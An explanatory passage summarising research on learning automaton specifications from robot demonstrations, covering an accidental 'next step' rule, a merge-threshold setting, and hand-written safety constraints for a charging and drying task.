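In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) used a different method to learn from the five demonstrations from 2018. Their program starts with a tree that contains each demonstration as a branch. It then merges points where the demonstrations seem to continue in similar ways, until it has a compact automaton. The automaton also records how often the demonstrator chose each option, so a robot can follow the demonstrator's preferences as well as the rules.

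This took less than 0.01 seconds. The automaton required the robot to reach a charger and to visit a drying tile if it got wet. It also required the robot to reach the charger one step after leaving the drying tile. Every demonstration that included a drying tile happened to end that way, so the program had no evidence that the robot could take longer. Watanabe and colleagues note that if the demonstrator didn't intend this extra requirement, more demonstrations would fix it.

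The 2018 program couldn't have made this mistake, because its hand-written grammar had no operator for "at the next step". With one, its scoring method might well have ranked the accidental rule higher. If 1% of random runs satisfied the accidental rule and 4% satisfied the drying rule, five demonstrations would make the accidental rule 4⁵, or 1,024, times as probable. But without the operator, the program also couldn't have learned a real rule about the next step.

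A more serious problem came from a setting that controls how readily the program merges points in the tree. With the setting at 0.4, the program learned the automaton with the accidental rule. At 4, it learned one that only required the robot to reach a charger, without the rules about lava and drying off. Watanabe and colleagues describe choosing this setting as an open problem.

They solve this by writing the safety rules by hand and learning only the rest. The program tracks the state of the safety rules at every point in the tree and merges two points only if that state is the same. If the demonstrations are safe and the labels are correct, every run that the learned automaton accepts therefore obeys the safety rules, whatever the setting. With the setting at 4 again, the program now produced a small automaton that included both the goal and the safety rules.

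In another experiment, the robot had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first. From 1,000 sampled demonstrations, the program learned an automaton with the right structure and probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. The researchers then moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck, and the robot's plan visited the fish first, which the task allows. For the charging task, they reused learned automata on other maps and with a robot that could only move diagonally, and the plans still met the requirements.

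But the safety formula for the charging task includes a slightly different version of the drying rule that the 2018 program had to discover. The language that Watanabe and colleagues use for safety rules has "always" and "next" but not "until", so they count steps instead. After stepping in water, the robot must not charge until it has visited a drying tile or stayed out of water for about ten steps, which they treat as long enough to get dry. A robot that stays out of water for long enough can therefore charge without visiting a drying tile. That may be sensible if the robot does dry in the air, but somebody who knows the robot has to confirm that it does.
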